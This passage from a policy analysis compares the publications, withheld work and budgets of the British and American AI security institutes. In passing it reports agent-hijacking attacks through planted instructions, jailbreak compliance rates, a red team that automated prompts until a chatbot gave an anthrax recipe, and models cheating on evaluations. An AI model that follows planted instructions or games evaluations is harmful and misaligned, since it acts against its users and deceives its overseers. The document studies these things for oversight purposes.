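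Even so, some of this work may have been under way before he spoke. By 6 May, ten weeks after the statement, the institute had built its set of criminal requests and tested models on it. A new team could perhaps have done that in ten weeks, or he may have given a name to work that staff were already doing.

The change in mandate doesn't easily explain the timing of the cyber posts. After adding "Security" to its name, the institute posted nothing mainly about cyber risk for the rest of 2025, according to the November copy of its blog, though that copy lacks the announcement of Inspect Cyber. It then published nine such posts in 2026. By then the institute was finding that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own doubled every few months, which was a good reason to publish more about them regardless of what the minister had said.

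### The American outputs

The American institute's written mandate changed more. In a June 2025 statement, the U.S. Department of Commerce said the institute would assess the AI systems of "adversary" countries, including possible backdoors and "malign foreign influence", and follow international AI competition. It would also defend American technology against burdensome regulation abroad.

Carvao thought the new name marked a change of priorities, but a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

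Checking who was right requires a full list of the institute's publications, and no single page has one. NIST's main list of updates has few entries for 2024. It omits some posts from the *CAISI Research Blog* and the first draft of the institute's guidance on misuse, which is on another NIST list. NIST's general catalogue, *Search Publications*, is little help because most of it comes from other parts of the agency. It gives 286 results, including papers on laser-cooled atoms and building fires, and only one of the newest fifteen has the institute's name in its title.

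Adding the DualChem benchmark and the joint tests published on the British blog to these sources gives 27 outputs up to November 2026. The list is probably incomplete, especially for 2024, so the growth in the total is weak evidence of a real increase.

| Main code | Before 3 June 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Agent hijacking | Request for information on agent security; red-teaming competition; Kimi K3 |
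| Chemical and biological | – | DualChem |
| Autonomy | – | Cheating on evaluations; incident practices |
| Cross-cutting: evaluations of Chinese models | – | DeepSeek (2025); DeepSeek V4 Pro; GLM-5.2; GLM-5.3 |
| Cross-cutting: other | Misuse guidance, first and second drafts; Claude 3.5 Sonnet; o1 | Measurement questions; transcript analysis; automated benchmarks; statistical models; monitoring; agent standards; uplift |
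| Notices | Meeting of the international network | Work with American developers; the network's list of practices; agreements with the General Services Administration and OpenMined |
| Total | 6 | 21 |

Nothing on either side of the date is mainly about societal impact, criminal misuse or bias.

Agent hijacking means planting instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it does something its user never asked for. It counts as cyber because a person causes the harm. The American agencies make almost the same distinction. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, covers "control incidents", in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. Under its definition, actions that result from planted instructions are instructed, so they don't count as the main cause of a control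 incident. The guidance is therefore coded as autonomy.

The request for information counts as cyber because NIST (2026) asked mainly about hijacking, backdoors and other exploits. The agent standards initiative, which NIST (2026) describes as a joint effort with its Information Technology Laboratory, counts as cross-cutting because it is meant to promote wider adoption and compatibility as well as security.

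The two drafts on misuse are also cross-cutting, but the second shows that some of the "new" priorities predated the change of administration. In January 2025, while Biden was still president, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced one appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse, and called these high-priority domains. The Commerce Department's list of "demonstrable risks" five months later covered the same domains.

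One risk, AI evading human control, did disappear from the official wording. NIST's January draft used a definition of dangerous models from Biden's executive order, which covered models that could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and models that could evade human control. The June mandate does not mention human control, but the institute has since published two outputs on autonomy, having published none before.

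MeriTalk reported that the White House was also pushing to move NIST from "existential risk evaluations" to security practices and measurement. The later outputs fit that new focus well, since seven of them are about measurement, guidance or standards. But the description fits the earlier work less well, because none of the five earlier outputs that aren't notices is mainly about existential risk.

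### Comparing Chinese and American models

The most obvious change is in which country's models the institute reports on. Before June 2025 it published evaluations of two particular models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, both American and both tested with the British before release. It has since published five evaluations, all of Chinese models. If the seven were in random order, the chance of the two American ones coming first would be 1 in 21.

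According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the September 2025 study responds to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs the institute to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. This is the clearest link between a political decision and a change in either country's publications.

The institute may still be testing American models. In March 2026 NIST described agreements with leading developers that gave it access to models before and after release and provided for confidential sharing of the results. The mandate may have changed which evaluations the institute publishes more than which ones it conducts.

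Is a comparison of Chinese and American models about a risk at all? The DeepSeek study covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and it had six main findings:

- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark.
- One American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance.
- Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions.
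- With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.
- Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025.

The hijacking result is about cyber risk, the jailbreak result is about safeguards, and the result on party narratives could count as societal impact. The findings on performance, cost and downloads are about competition. They matter to a government that wants other countries to buy American AI, but a model's cost or popularity is not in itself a harm.

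Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded from the study that dependence on a rival's technology is itself a danger, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A backdoor in widely used software would be harmful, but the harm would be sabotage or spying, which a codebook can record as cyber risk whichever country the model came from.

In July 2026, UK AISI studied two Chinese models that the American institute had already assessed, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, without this framing. It tested how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks and found a gap of four to seven months. The British post has a clear risk type, while the summaries of the American assessments don't name one.

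It therefore seems better to record the developer's country in a separate column than to add "China" to the list of risks. Without that column, a table of risk types would barely show the largest change in the American record, because four of the five evaluations of Chinese models are cross-cutting under the rules used here, as were the two evaluations of American models they replaced.

### Ministers, staff or better models

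A shift in the counts after a new mandate could have at least three causes: ministers may have ordered it, staff may have changed their minds or been replaced by people with other interests, or models may have gained capabilities that no institute could ignore. The AI Security Institute says its programme has changed in response to AI capabilities and risks as well as government and international priorities, and it doesn't try to separate the effects of these factors.

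The publications from before a change also don't show what staff would have done without instructions. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) cites the section of Biden's executive order that called for such guidelines. The American comparison is therefore between the results of two presidents' instructions.

Work that began before a change is useful evidence because the change can't have caused it, and the hijacking research is the best example. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* dates from 17 January 2025. American and British testers wrote new attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised the success rate from 11 percent to 81 percent. The DeepSeek study measured the same weakness eight months later. In 2026, NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported more than 250,000 attempted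 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least one succeeded against each model. The research continued after the institute was renamed, and the institute also began using it to rank American models against Chinese ones.

Official accounts of why work happened can be misleading. In its March 2026 presentation, NIST placed the January 2025 hijacking post under an item of the AI Action Plan, which the White House released six months after the post. The post's page now credits the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that didn't exist when the post was published, although the description of one chart still has the old initials, AISI. Sorting outputs by the institute's name would therefore put this post in the wrong period.

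The switch to "super intelligence" can mislead in the same way. NASA's explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024) now uses the new term but keeps its May 2024 publication date, so a search could make the term look more than two years older than it is.

Like early work, dated plans can show that a priority predates the renaming. In its May 2024 progress report, UK AISI called agents "a big topic internally" and announced a programme on society's resilience to AI. In August 2024, it announced a series of projects on loss of control and autonomy. These plans make the later posts on autonomy and society look much less like products of the renaming.

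By contrast, the American schedule probably changed after March 2026, although the mandate stayed the same. That month, NIST listed two upcoming sets of guidelines, one on agent security and one to help developers prevent distillation, in which a rival model is trained on their own model's answers. Neither had appeared under that description on its list of updates by late November. The institute had instead published the practices for incidents and NIST's draft on uplift. The most likely reason for the incident practices is that AI agents had begun attacking real systems during tests.

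Comparing the two institutes can also help separate the effects of mandates and models, because a new mandate should affect only the institute that received it, while better models should affect both at about the same time. Both have published on models that cheat in evaluations, the Americans in December 2025 and the British in July 2026, and both published on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in October 2026. Since their governments had given them quite different instructions, the models are the more plausible cause of this overlap. The American reports comparing Chinese models with American ones have no real British equivalent, which again suggests that the mandate was the cause.

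NIST's description of duties after the second American renaming is nearly word for word the June 2025 text, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the mandate can't explain any change in the mix of outputs since then. The three outputs since the renaming concern incidents, chemistry and uplift, and none evaluates a Chinese model. Three outputs are very few, but they suggest how much the mix can vary from one season to the next under the same mandate.

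Research also takes time, so the first outputs after a change in mandate mostly reflect earlier decisions. Leaving out the British posts from the six months after the renaming, to allow for this, makes little difference. Among the remaining posts with a risk type, autonomy's share is 42 percent instead of 45, and cyber's is 27 percent instead of 24. Six months is only a guess at how long a project lasts. The institutes could make the guess unnecessary by printing on each publication when the work started, along with who requested it.

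## Work that is withheld or classified

Such notes would help readers only with published work. Both institutes also withhold some finished work from the public. Some of it is classified, so official secrecy rules restrict who may see it, and the rest stays private for other reasons, such as a promise to a company. As the formula for published share implies, withholding work distorts a count of publications only if release rates differ between risks, and they seem to differ a great deal.

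### Chemistry and biology in Britain

The AI Security Institute says it cannot publish everything about its research programme, but its research agenda has a section on each of five of its six risk areas, with research aims, methods and future plans. The sixth, dual-use science, appears only in the list of priorities and in a footnote, where the institute declines to go into details.

Other parts of the agenda confirm that the work exists. The staff who try to get the best performance out of models list dual-use science, cyber-offence and autonomous systems among the institute's "most impactful domains". The staff who test safeguards mention working with a dual-use science team.

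In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI refers to laboratory tests by names like "Task B (Virology)" and explains that it keeps the details of high-risk tests private to prevent misuse. It is more open about its tests for other risks. The section on criminal misuse, for example, includes a sample request about embezzlement.

The results for particular models are the best evidence that release rates differ. In 2026, AISI published posts on the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, but no title or summary on its blog that year gives a named model's results in chemistry or biology. AISI does have such results. It wrote in the Trends Report that every frontier model it was then testing could beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

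The first two posts labelled Chem-Bio, from October 2026, both concern defences. One is the study of data filtering in protein models. The other is about whether restricting access to biological AI tools still works if coding agents can rebuild them from a published paper. Neither summary mentions how much a general-purpose model would help someone make a weapon. Two posts are too few to show a policy, but the institute may find work on defences easier to release than work on dangers.

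### What a count by title misses

The Trends Report has seven pages on chemistry and biology and three on cyber. The blog posts counted in this report have almost the opposite emphasis, with three mainly about chemical and biological risk and eleven about cyber.

Those seven pages cover several studies. In one, the institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions on each of chemistry and biology, and had people with PhDs answer them to set a baseline. Models first beat the experts in 2024 and by late 2025 were scoring up to 60 percent higher. In another study, people without scientific training wrote protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet. The institute also observed novices attempting difficult laboratory tasks with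 a model's help, and said it hoped to release more of those results.

None of this counts towards chemical and biological risk on the blog, because the post announcing the report doesn't mention a specific risk in its title or summary.

A post from September 2024 has the same problem. Its title and summary describe a method for testing models with hundreds of questions but don't give the questions' subject. The institute's Trends Report cites the post when explaining the expert baseline for the chemistry and biology questions.

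Reading the documents therefore turns up chemistry or biology in at least six of the 97 posts: the two from October 2026, Long-Form Tasks, the May 2024 update, the post on question-and-answer tests and the announcement of the Trends Report. Biology also appears in work on safeguards. In one comparison, the institute's experts took 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that got one model to answer biological misuse requests, and more than seven hours to find one for a model released six months later.

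The institute describes the chemistry and biology results as a subset, so readers learn only part of what it has done. It also pools the results, saying it wants to show trends and not compare particular models or developers. Pooled results are good evidence that the institute works on a subject, but they combine what could have been dozens of publications into one.

### The American halt

Cyber is the clearest example of a subject that the US government has moved out of public view. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough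 to be "covered frontier models". Companies can volunteer to give the government access to these models, under terms that include confidentiality and nondisclosure, for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

The order gives NIST's director a consulting role but doesn't name the American institute or require it to stop publishing. It doesn't mention chemistry or biology either.

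The instruction to stop became public a week later, when The Wall Street Journal reported it, citing unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. The institute would continue to test models and work with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

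The Journal reported that concern about misuse of the newest models was one reason for the pause. But some officials also thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing, so a dispute over who should review models may have contributed.

On 26 June, Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director. Budd supported a role for the NSA but asked them to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help outside researchers, and that the institute's public reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

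Three weeks later the institute published another report on a Chinese model. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 17 July, summarises a 21-page assessment. The institute found that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. It also found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did.

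A detailed joint British and American study of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, and it deals only with cyber, the subject of the classified benchmarking. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

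The institute later also assessed GLM-5.3. It published two model evaluations in the year between its first renaming and the reported halt, and has published three since. By that count alone, it would appear to have become more open.

Scale AI published DualChem, the chemistry benchmark, in October after testing about 30 frontier models on it. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the questions would stay private. A search of only the institute's website could easily miss the benchmark.

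### Does the halt still stand?

The most recent account is ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. It says the institute "has stopped publishing its research". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the institute had published three model assessments since June and helped write the guidance on AI incidents in October.

The AP report is probably right about a narrower category, reports on the safety of American models. But the institute's last published evaluation of a specific American model was of o1, in December 2024, 18 months before the reported halt, so a ban on such reports would not have visibly changed the institute's list of publications.

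American models still appear in assessments of Chinese models as points of comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes some information about Opus 4.6, and the Kimi K3 study gives success rates for leading American models in the same simulated attack.

So the halt either never covered Chinese models or stopped covering them within six weeks. It seems to remain in force for American models, at least in practice. The government appears not to have officially announced its start or end, and the White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the institute. Two former officials told the AP that the institute's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which makes it harder to know who decides what the institute releases.

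The institute's reports on Chinese models may no longer cover propaganda and censorship. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August that the institute had reportedly stopped publishing findings on these subjects. Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to study them and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". NIST's account of the 2025 study of DeepSeek's models included censorship among the headline findings, whereas the stated aims of the full GLM-5.2 assessment, NIST (2026), are to assess capabilities, security and safeguards.

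Khanna's complaint fits those two reports. The Kimi K3 study is weaker evidence for it, because its evaluators say the way the model was hosted limited them to selected cyber tests. Either way, a count of publications wouldn't show the change, since an evaluation counts as one output with or without a chapter on censorship.

### Tests done and tests published

Some accounts of the halt in publishing make CAISI sound far more open than it was. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, says that the institute had "already published more than 40 model evaluations".

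In NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the institute said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that remained unreleased.

By that date the institute had published evaluations of four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, and two generations of DeepSeek model. It had published the second DeepSeek evaluation only four days earlier. The four make up fewer than one in ten of the evaluations it had completed. The true rate may be below 5 percent, because the announcement is about evaluations under agreements with developers and doesn't name DeepSeek among them, so the two DeepSeek evaluations may not belong in the count. The institute didn't say how many of the 40 concerned each risk, so these figures can't show whether it was more secretive about biology than about cyber.

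Britain's AISI reported in December 2025 that it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. The titles and summaries on its blog up to then name five, or about one in six: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, and three Claude models that it tested for misalignment. The full reports and papers may name others.

The two countries' rates aren't directly comparable, because one counts systems and the other counts evaluations, and a system may have several evaluations. The British institute also published many of its results in the Trends Report without naming the models. Those results show which risks the institute tests for, but not whether a particular model is dangerous.

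### How much work could be hidden?

Even a rough guess at the release rate can put limits on the amount of withheld work. Suppose that an institute has published two outputs on chemical and biological risk, and that it releases between 5 and 50 percent of its finished work on the subject. Dividing the published number by the release rate gives the finished number:

- At a release rate of 50 percent, 2 / 0.5 = 4 finished pieces.
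- At a release rate of 5 percent, 2 / 0.05 = 40 finished pieces.

The institute may therefore have done anything from a few small projects to the work of a large team. The lower rate is plausible, since the American institute's rate for model evaluations was between just under 5 percent and just under 10 percent.

Chance widens the range. If each piece had a 5 percent chance of release, an institute with 100 finished pieces would publish two or fewer about 12 percent of the time.

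Comparing the work done on two risks takes less guesswork, because only the ratio of their release rates matters. The British blog has 11 posts mainly about cyber and 3 mainly about chemical and biological risk. If each post represents the same amount of work, a release rate about 3.7 times higher for cyber would mean that the institute has finished equal amounts of work on both. For example, it could have released half of its cyber work and 14 percent of its chemical and biological work.

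The institute publishes cyber results model by model but pools its biology results in a single report, which could plausibly explain a gap of that size. The blog count is therefore poor evidence that the institute puts more effort into cyber than into chemical and biological risk.

Secrecy is a much less convincing explanation for the lack of posts on bias. A study of whether a model treats job applicants unfairly wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, so the institute should release a fairly high share of such studies. If it released half of them, the chance that five finished studies would all stay private would be about 3 percent. The institute could have done one or two such studies without publishing them, but probably not many.

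### Is secrecy a sign of priority?

Secrecy may also indicate an institute's priorities. Governments don't usually hide work on trivial dangers, so if an institute names a subject as a priority and then refuses to discuss it, it probably takes that subject very seriously.

Withheld work is a reasonable explanation for a lack of publications on dual-use science in Britain, because the agenda and the Trends Report show that such work exists. Without independent evidence of this kind, the explanation can't be tested, since a risk would count as a priority whether the institute published many papers on it or none. By that reasoning, even an absence of publications on bias would show that bias was a priority.

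The reason the work is private also matters, and one possible reason is an agreement with a company. NIST says that developers often give the American institute models with reduced safeguards or none, and a company could have good commercial reasons to keep results from those models confidential. The terms of these agreements are hard to check. In May, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

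The White House finalised the rules for the new voluntary testing in August but had not released them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

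Agreements with companies could explain why the American institute publishes evaluations of Chinese models but not American ones. GLM-5.2, for example, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and test it without the developer's permission. But public reports in 2024 covered Anthropic and OpenAI models, so these agreements don't always prevent publication.

Agreements with developers are a weaker explanation for the British institute's silence on biology. The institute published its cyber results for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI evidently did not object to publishing evaluations of that model in general. OpenAI could have objected only to the biology results, but the most likely reason would still be the subject's sensitivity.

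Institutes may also leave null results unpublished. If a test shows that a model can't do anything dangerous, staff may see little point in writing it up, and a risk with many such tests would look neglected. The British institute does publish some null results. In the Trends Report, it says it had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves or to underperform on tests. Its main results in chemistry and biology weren't null, since the models were beating experts.

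Institutes also keep test questions private because developers may train models on public ones, and a high score would then show only that a model has seen the answers. Scale's executive gave this reason for keeping DualChem's questions private. The same reason would apply to an arithmetic test, so it isn't evidence of how dangerous chemistry is.

The danger of the information best explains most of the secrecy around British work on chemical and biological risk. That is good evidence that the British institute considers the risk serious, but not that it spends more on this risk than on cyber, because one short study of a nerve agent might need as much secrecy as a hundred. The American halt is weaker evidence of the American institute's priorities, since the White House made the decision.

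## Counts compared with money, staff and grants

A budget could show whether an institute had funded one short study or a hundred, without revealing what any of them found. Both governments publish how much their institutes receive, but neither appears to have published how the money is divided among risks. The available evidence is partial and consists of lists of grants, job adverts, and one outside estimate of what the American institute's work should cost.

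### Two budgets without a breakdown

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) gives the largest figure for the British institute, £360 million of government money, but doesn't state which years it covers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran the institute, had planned to give it £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). These amounts total £306 million, so the larger figure probably includes earlier spending.

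The department later raised the 2025–26 figure to £69 million. The institute is a single line in a table of research budgets in DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a request for Parliament to approve revised spending. The table lists no spending for the previous year, with the explanation that the institute "was established at the start of 2025-26". But the institute published its first test results in May 2024, so the money for that work must be elsewhere in the accounts. The table therefore can't be used to compare budgets before and after the institute was renamed in February 2025.

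In October 2026 the Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute, again without a split. (Adding this to the £240 million planned for the four years from 2026 also gives £360 million, but that must be a coincidence, because the newspaper's figure is five months older.)

The same announcement, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), does list funding by risk for work outside the institute: £165 million for biosecurity (including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab) and £130 million for two cyber defence programmes. On this evidence, the government gives somewhat higher priority to biosecurity than to cyber defence, whereas the institute's blog has 11 posts mainly about cyber and 3 about chemical and biological risk.

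The two comparisons measure different things, though. The new lab will use AI to detect biological threats, and the rest of the biosecurity money will go to surveillance and to medical countermeasures for priority pathogens. Much of that would be useful in a natural pandemic. None of it pays for testing whether a chatbot can help someone make a weapon, which is the institute's job. But if the lab does some biological research that the institute would otherwise have done, the institute could publish less on biology while the government spends far more on it.

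Ministers' answers in Parliament are no more detailed. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra listed cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems as the institute's subjects, but gave no spending figures. The question was whether the institute should have regulatory powers, so she had little reason to give any. Someone could ask for the figures in a freedom-of-information request, although the government can withhold information on national security grounds.

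The American institute has a much smaller budget. Congress appropriated $55 million for NIST's AI research in the 2026 financial year, including $10 million for the institute, according to a letter to Congress from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies (ARI 2026). The signatories want the sums increased. The institute also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, therefore puts the American institute's 2026 budget at about $15 million. The British institute's £69 million is about six times as much at the exchange rate The New York Times used.

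The administration requested $27 million for 2027 according to IFP, or $28 million according to *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Both sources start from a base of $11 million but differ on the size of the increase. Gates and Szakal say the money would pay for testing related to cyber, chemical and biological threats, for analysis of Chinese models and for assessments of AI progress, but they give no figure for any of these.

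### What the staff numbers add

The British institute has grown to more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026). A job advert, the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, gives a pay range of £65,000 to £145,000. If 100 people earned the maximum, their pay would total £14.5 million, 21 percent of the 2025–26 budget. Employers' taxes and pensions would add to this, and senior leaders can earn more. Even so, most of the budget evidently goes on other things, presumably including computing, contractors and grants.

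Staff time and money could give quite different pictures of an institute's priorities. A team that runs thousands of automated tests on expensive models might have a tenth of the staff but account for a third of the spending. Effort share covers both, so an institute that published only a list of staff by team would leave out much of the information needed to estimate it.

Such a list wouldn't separate the blog's two leading risks, cyber and autonomy, anyway. The advert is for the Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team, which tests models' abilities in cybersecurity, autonomy and AI research. The advertised work includes building simulated networks for AI agents to attack and checking whether models cheat in evaluations. In the count of blog posts, the first kind of work came under cyber and the second under autonomy, but the same people may do both.

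Chemical and biological work has at least some staff of its own. The job site Built In London lists three vacancies at the institute, including one to lead the delivery of a research programme on chemical and biological risk. The other two are for software engineers whose work could serve any risk. Three adverts can't show how many people work on a subject, and a vacancy may mean only that someone has left. But the chemical and biological vacancy suggests a continuing programme, which the blog did not show before October 2026.

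Some teams whose names don't mention biology also work on it. When a reporter from The New York Times visited in May, four members of the red team were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. After it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. If the institute published the method as a general jailbreak, the post would count as cross-cutting, even though four staff members had spent at least part of a day testing for a biological risk.

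### Where the grants go

The British institute itemises only its spending on grants. It has three main grant programmes, one of which, the Alignment Project, supports outside research on making AI systems act as people intend. That programme has 60 projects and £27 million, part of it from partners. The other two offer up to £200,000 per project. This table compares the three programmes with the posts on the institute's blog.

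| Programme | Money | Main subject | Posts on that subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million, partly from partners | Autonomy | 18 |
| Systemic safety grants | At most £4 million, for 20 projects | Societal impact | 8 |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | Several | No clear match |

Autonomy has a little over twice as many posts as societal impact, but nearly seven times as much grant funding. Even if partners had provided half of the £27 million, the institute's own contribution would be more than three times the maximum for the systemic grants.

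The systemic programme is the easiest to examine because the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* names all 20 projects. Coded by title, with help from the institute's summary of themes, 14 fall under societal impact, including studies of disinformation during security incidents, AI in judicial decisions, and training for workers who use automated machinery. Five are about how AI agents behave, such as whether they compete or collude, and fit best under autonomy. The last is about running AI models confidentially and fits none of the risk types.

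The institute hasn't given individual funding amounts for these projects. If each received the maximum of £200,000, the societal projects would cost £2.8 million in total and the autonomy projects £1 million.

One of the five autonomy projects, on AI agents that operate computers, could also count as cyber. None of the other 19 projects is mainly about cyberattacks, weapons or crime, and none of the 20 titles mentions bias. That omission is perhaps more significant here than on the blog, because this programme was set aside for harms to society and funded research on local government, healthcare and the courts, where discrimination is a familiar worry. Some of these projects may still study bias, even though their titles don't mention it.

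Applicants and reviewers also influenced which projects the institute chose. More than 300 applicants sent in proposals, over 150 outside reviewers cut these to 82, and an expert panel assessed the shortlist before the institute made its final selection. A topic could be missing because the institute didn't want it, because reviewers thought the proposals were poor, or because nobody proposed it.

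This programme adds nothing to the blog count, because the two posts about it are notices and the resulting papers will mostly appear under the names of universities. Counting each funded project as an output would raise societal impact from 8 to 22, and autonomy from 18 to as many as 83 if all 60 alignment projects belong there. An institute that pays others to do its research can look much less interested in a subject than one that does the same research itself.

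The Challenge Fund's spending is harder to classify by risk. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced the fund in March 2025, less than three weeks after the institute was renamed, as the first grant fund created under the new name. Its subjects included preventing misuse, protecting critical systems and keeping humans in control of AI. If the institute spent the full £5 million, it must have funded at least 25 projects, but the money cannot be divided among risks without a list of awards and amounts.

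The institute said it would favour proposals that would not go ahead without its support, so a subject well funded elsewhere would get less from it.

Grants, like publications, can leave out sensitive research. An open competition with 150 reviewers is a poor way to commission research on how to make a nerve agent, and the institute would more likely do such work itself or through other parts of government. The absence of weapons research from the systemic grants therefore doesn't confirm that the institute spends little on it, and the blog can't confirm this either.

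### A budget by task

The most detailed account of what an institute's work should cost is IFP's estimate for the American one. IFP took the duties in President Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary's June 2025 statement, worked out the staff each would need, and compared the results with staffing at similar organisations. A limited version of the institute would cost $26 million a year. It would run basic tests on new American and foreign models, but do little with industry or other countries. A version able to carry out every duty would cost $84 million:

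| Task | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million |
| Leadership, support staff, computing, contracts and other overheads | About $32 million |
| **Total** | **Up to $84 million** |

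IFP is arguing for a bigger budget, and its figures are estimates of what the institute should spend, not records of what it has spent. They do show how an organisation of this kind might draw up a budget, with each line covering several risks. The $24.6 million for evaluations and standards, for example, would pay for tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, whether foreign models contain backdoors, and how well safeguards resist attack. Even if NIST published every line of an official budget in this form, readers couldn't tell how much was meant for each risk.

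IFP's assumptions also suggest that a split of staff by risk could be a misleading guide to priorities. IFP expects the institute to develop tests for chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive threats with other agencies, such as the Department of Energy, so the institute would need fewer staff for them. It might then have a small biology team because the Energy Department has a large one. Similarly, IFP assigns few people to tests of general ability because companies already do these well.

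### Why some outputs cost more

IFP's model also gives a rough cost of $350,000 a year for each technical employee. This is a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, multiplied by 1.8 to cover other expenses. At that rate, a blog post that takes one person a week costs less than $7,000, and a study that takes three people a year costs more than $1 million.

Cyber evaluations can be expensive to build but cheap to reuse. The British institute tests models by having them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range has a 32-step attack that would take a skilled person about 20 hours, according to The New York Times. Engineers have to build the network and check that the attack works, but they can then reuse it for other models. IFP expects that evaluations, once built, could run for many years before needing major updates. The British institute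 released its results for Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, though it had been able to start testing earlier.

Laboratory studies with human participants offer fewer savings of this kind, because staff can reuse the protocol when a better model appears but must recruit and supervise new participants. The British institute has observed novices doing laboratory work with AI help, but doesn't appear to have published what this cost. The nearest public figure is the £200,000 limit on each of its systemic grants, which were meant to fund about a year of outside research. That amount can cover a study of disinformation or wearable devices, but might not cover a trial with dozens of novices in a secure laboratory.

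In an invented example, a cyber team and a biology team each have five years of staff time, worth $1.75 million at IFP's rate. The cyber team spends four of those years building a cyber range and the fifth testing ten models on it. The biology team spends two and a half years on each of two laboratory studies. If the teams publish one report on each test and each study, the institute will have ten outputs on cyber and two on biology for the same amount of staff time.

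In the following period, the cyber team already has its range, so the same staff could test fifty models if companies released that many. Its output would jump even though nobody had moved to cyber from another subject. This weakens the case for trusting changes in counts more than the counts themselves. Part of the rise in the British institute's cyber posts in 2026 could result from work it did before that year.

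Moderate differences in effort per output and in secrecy could also combine to explain the gap. If each cyber output took half as much effort as a chemical or biological one, and the institute released twice as large a fraction of its cyber outputs, equal effort in the two areas would produce four cyber posts for every chemical or biological one, slightly more than the blog's actual ratio.

### How health research funders do it

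Medical research funders have a similar problem. Patients, charities and politicians want to know how much they spend on cancer or dementia, and a count of papers would be a poor measure of that. Funders instead classify their grants and add up the money in each category.

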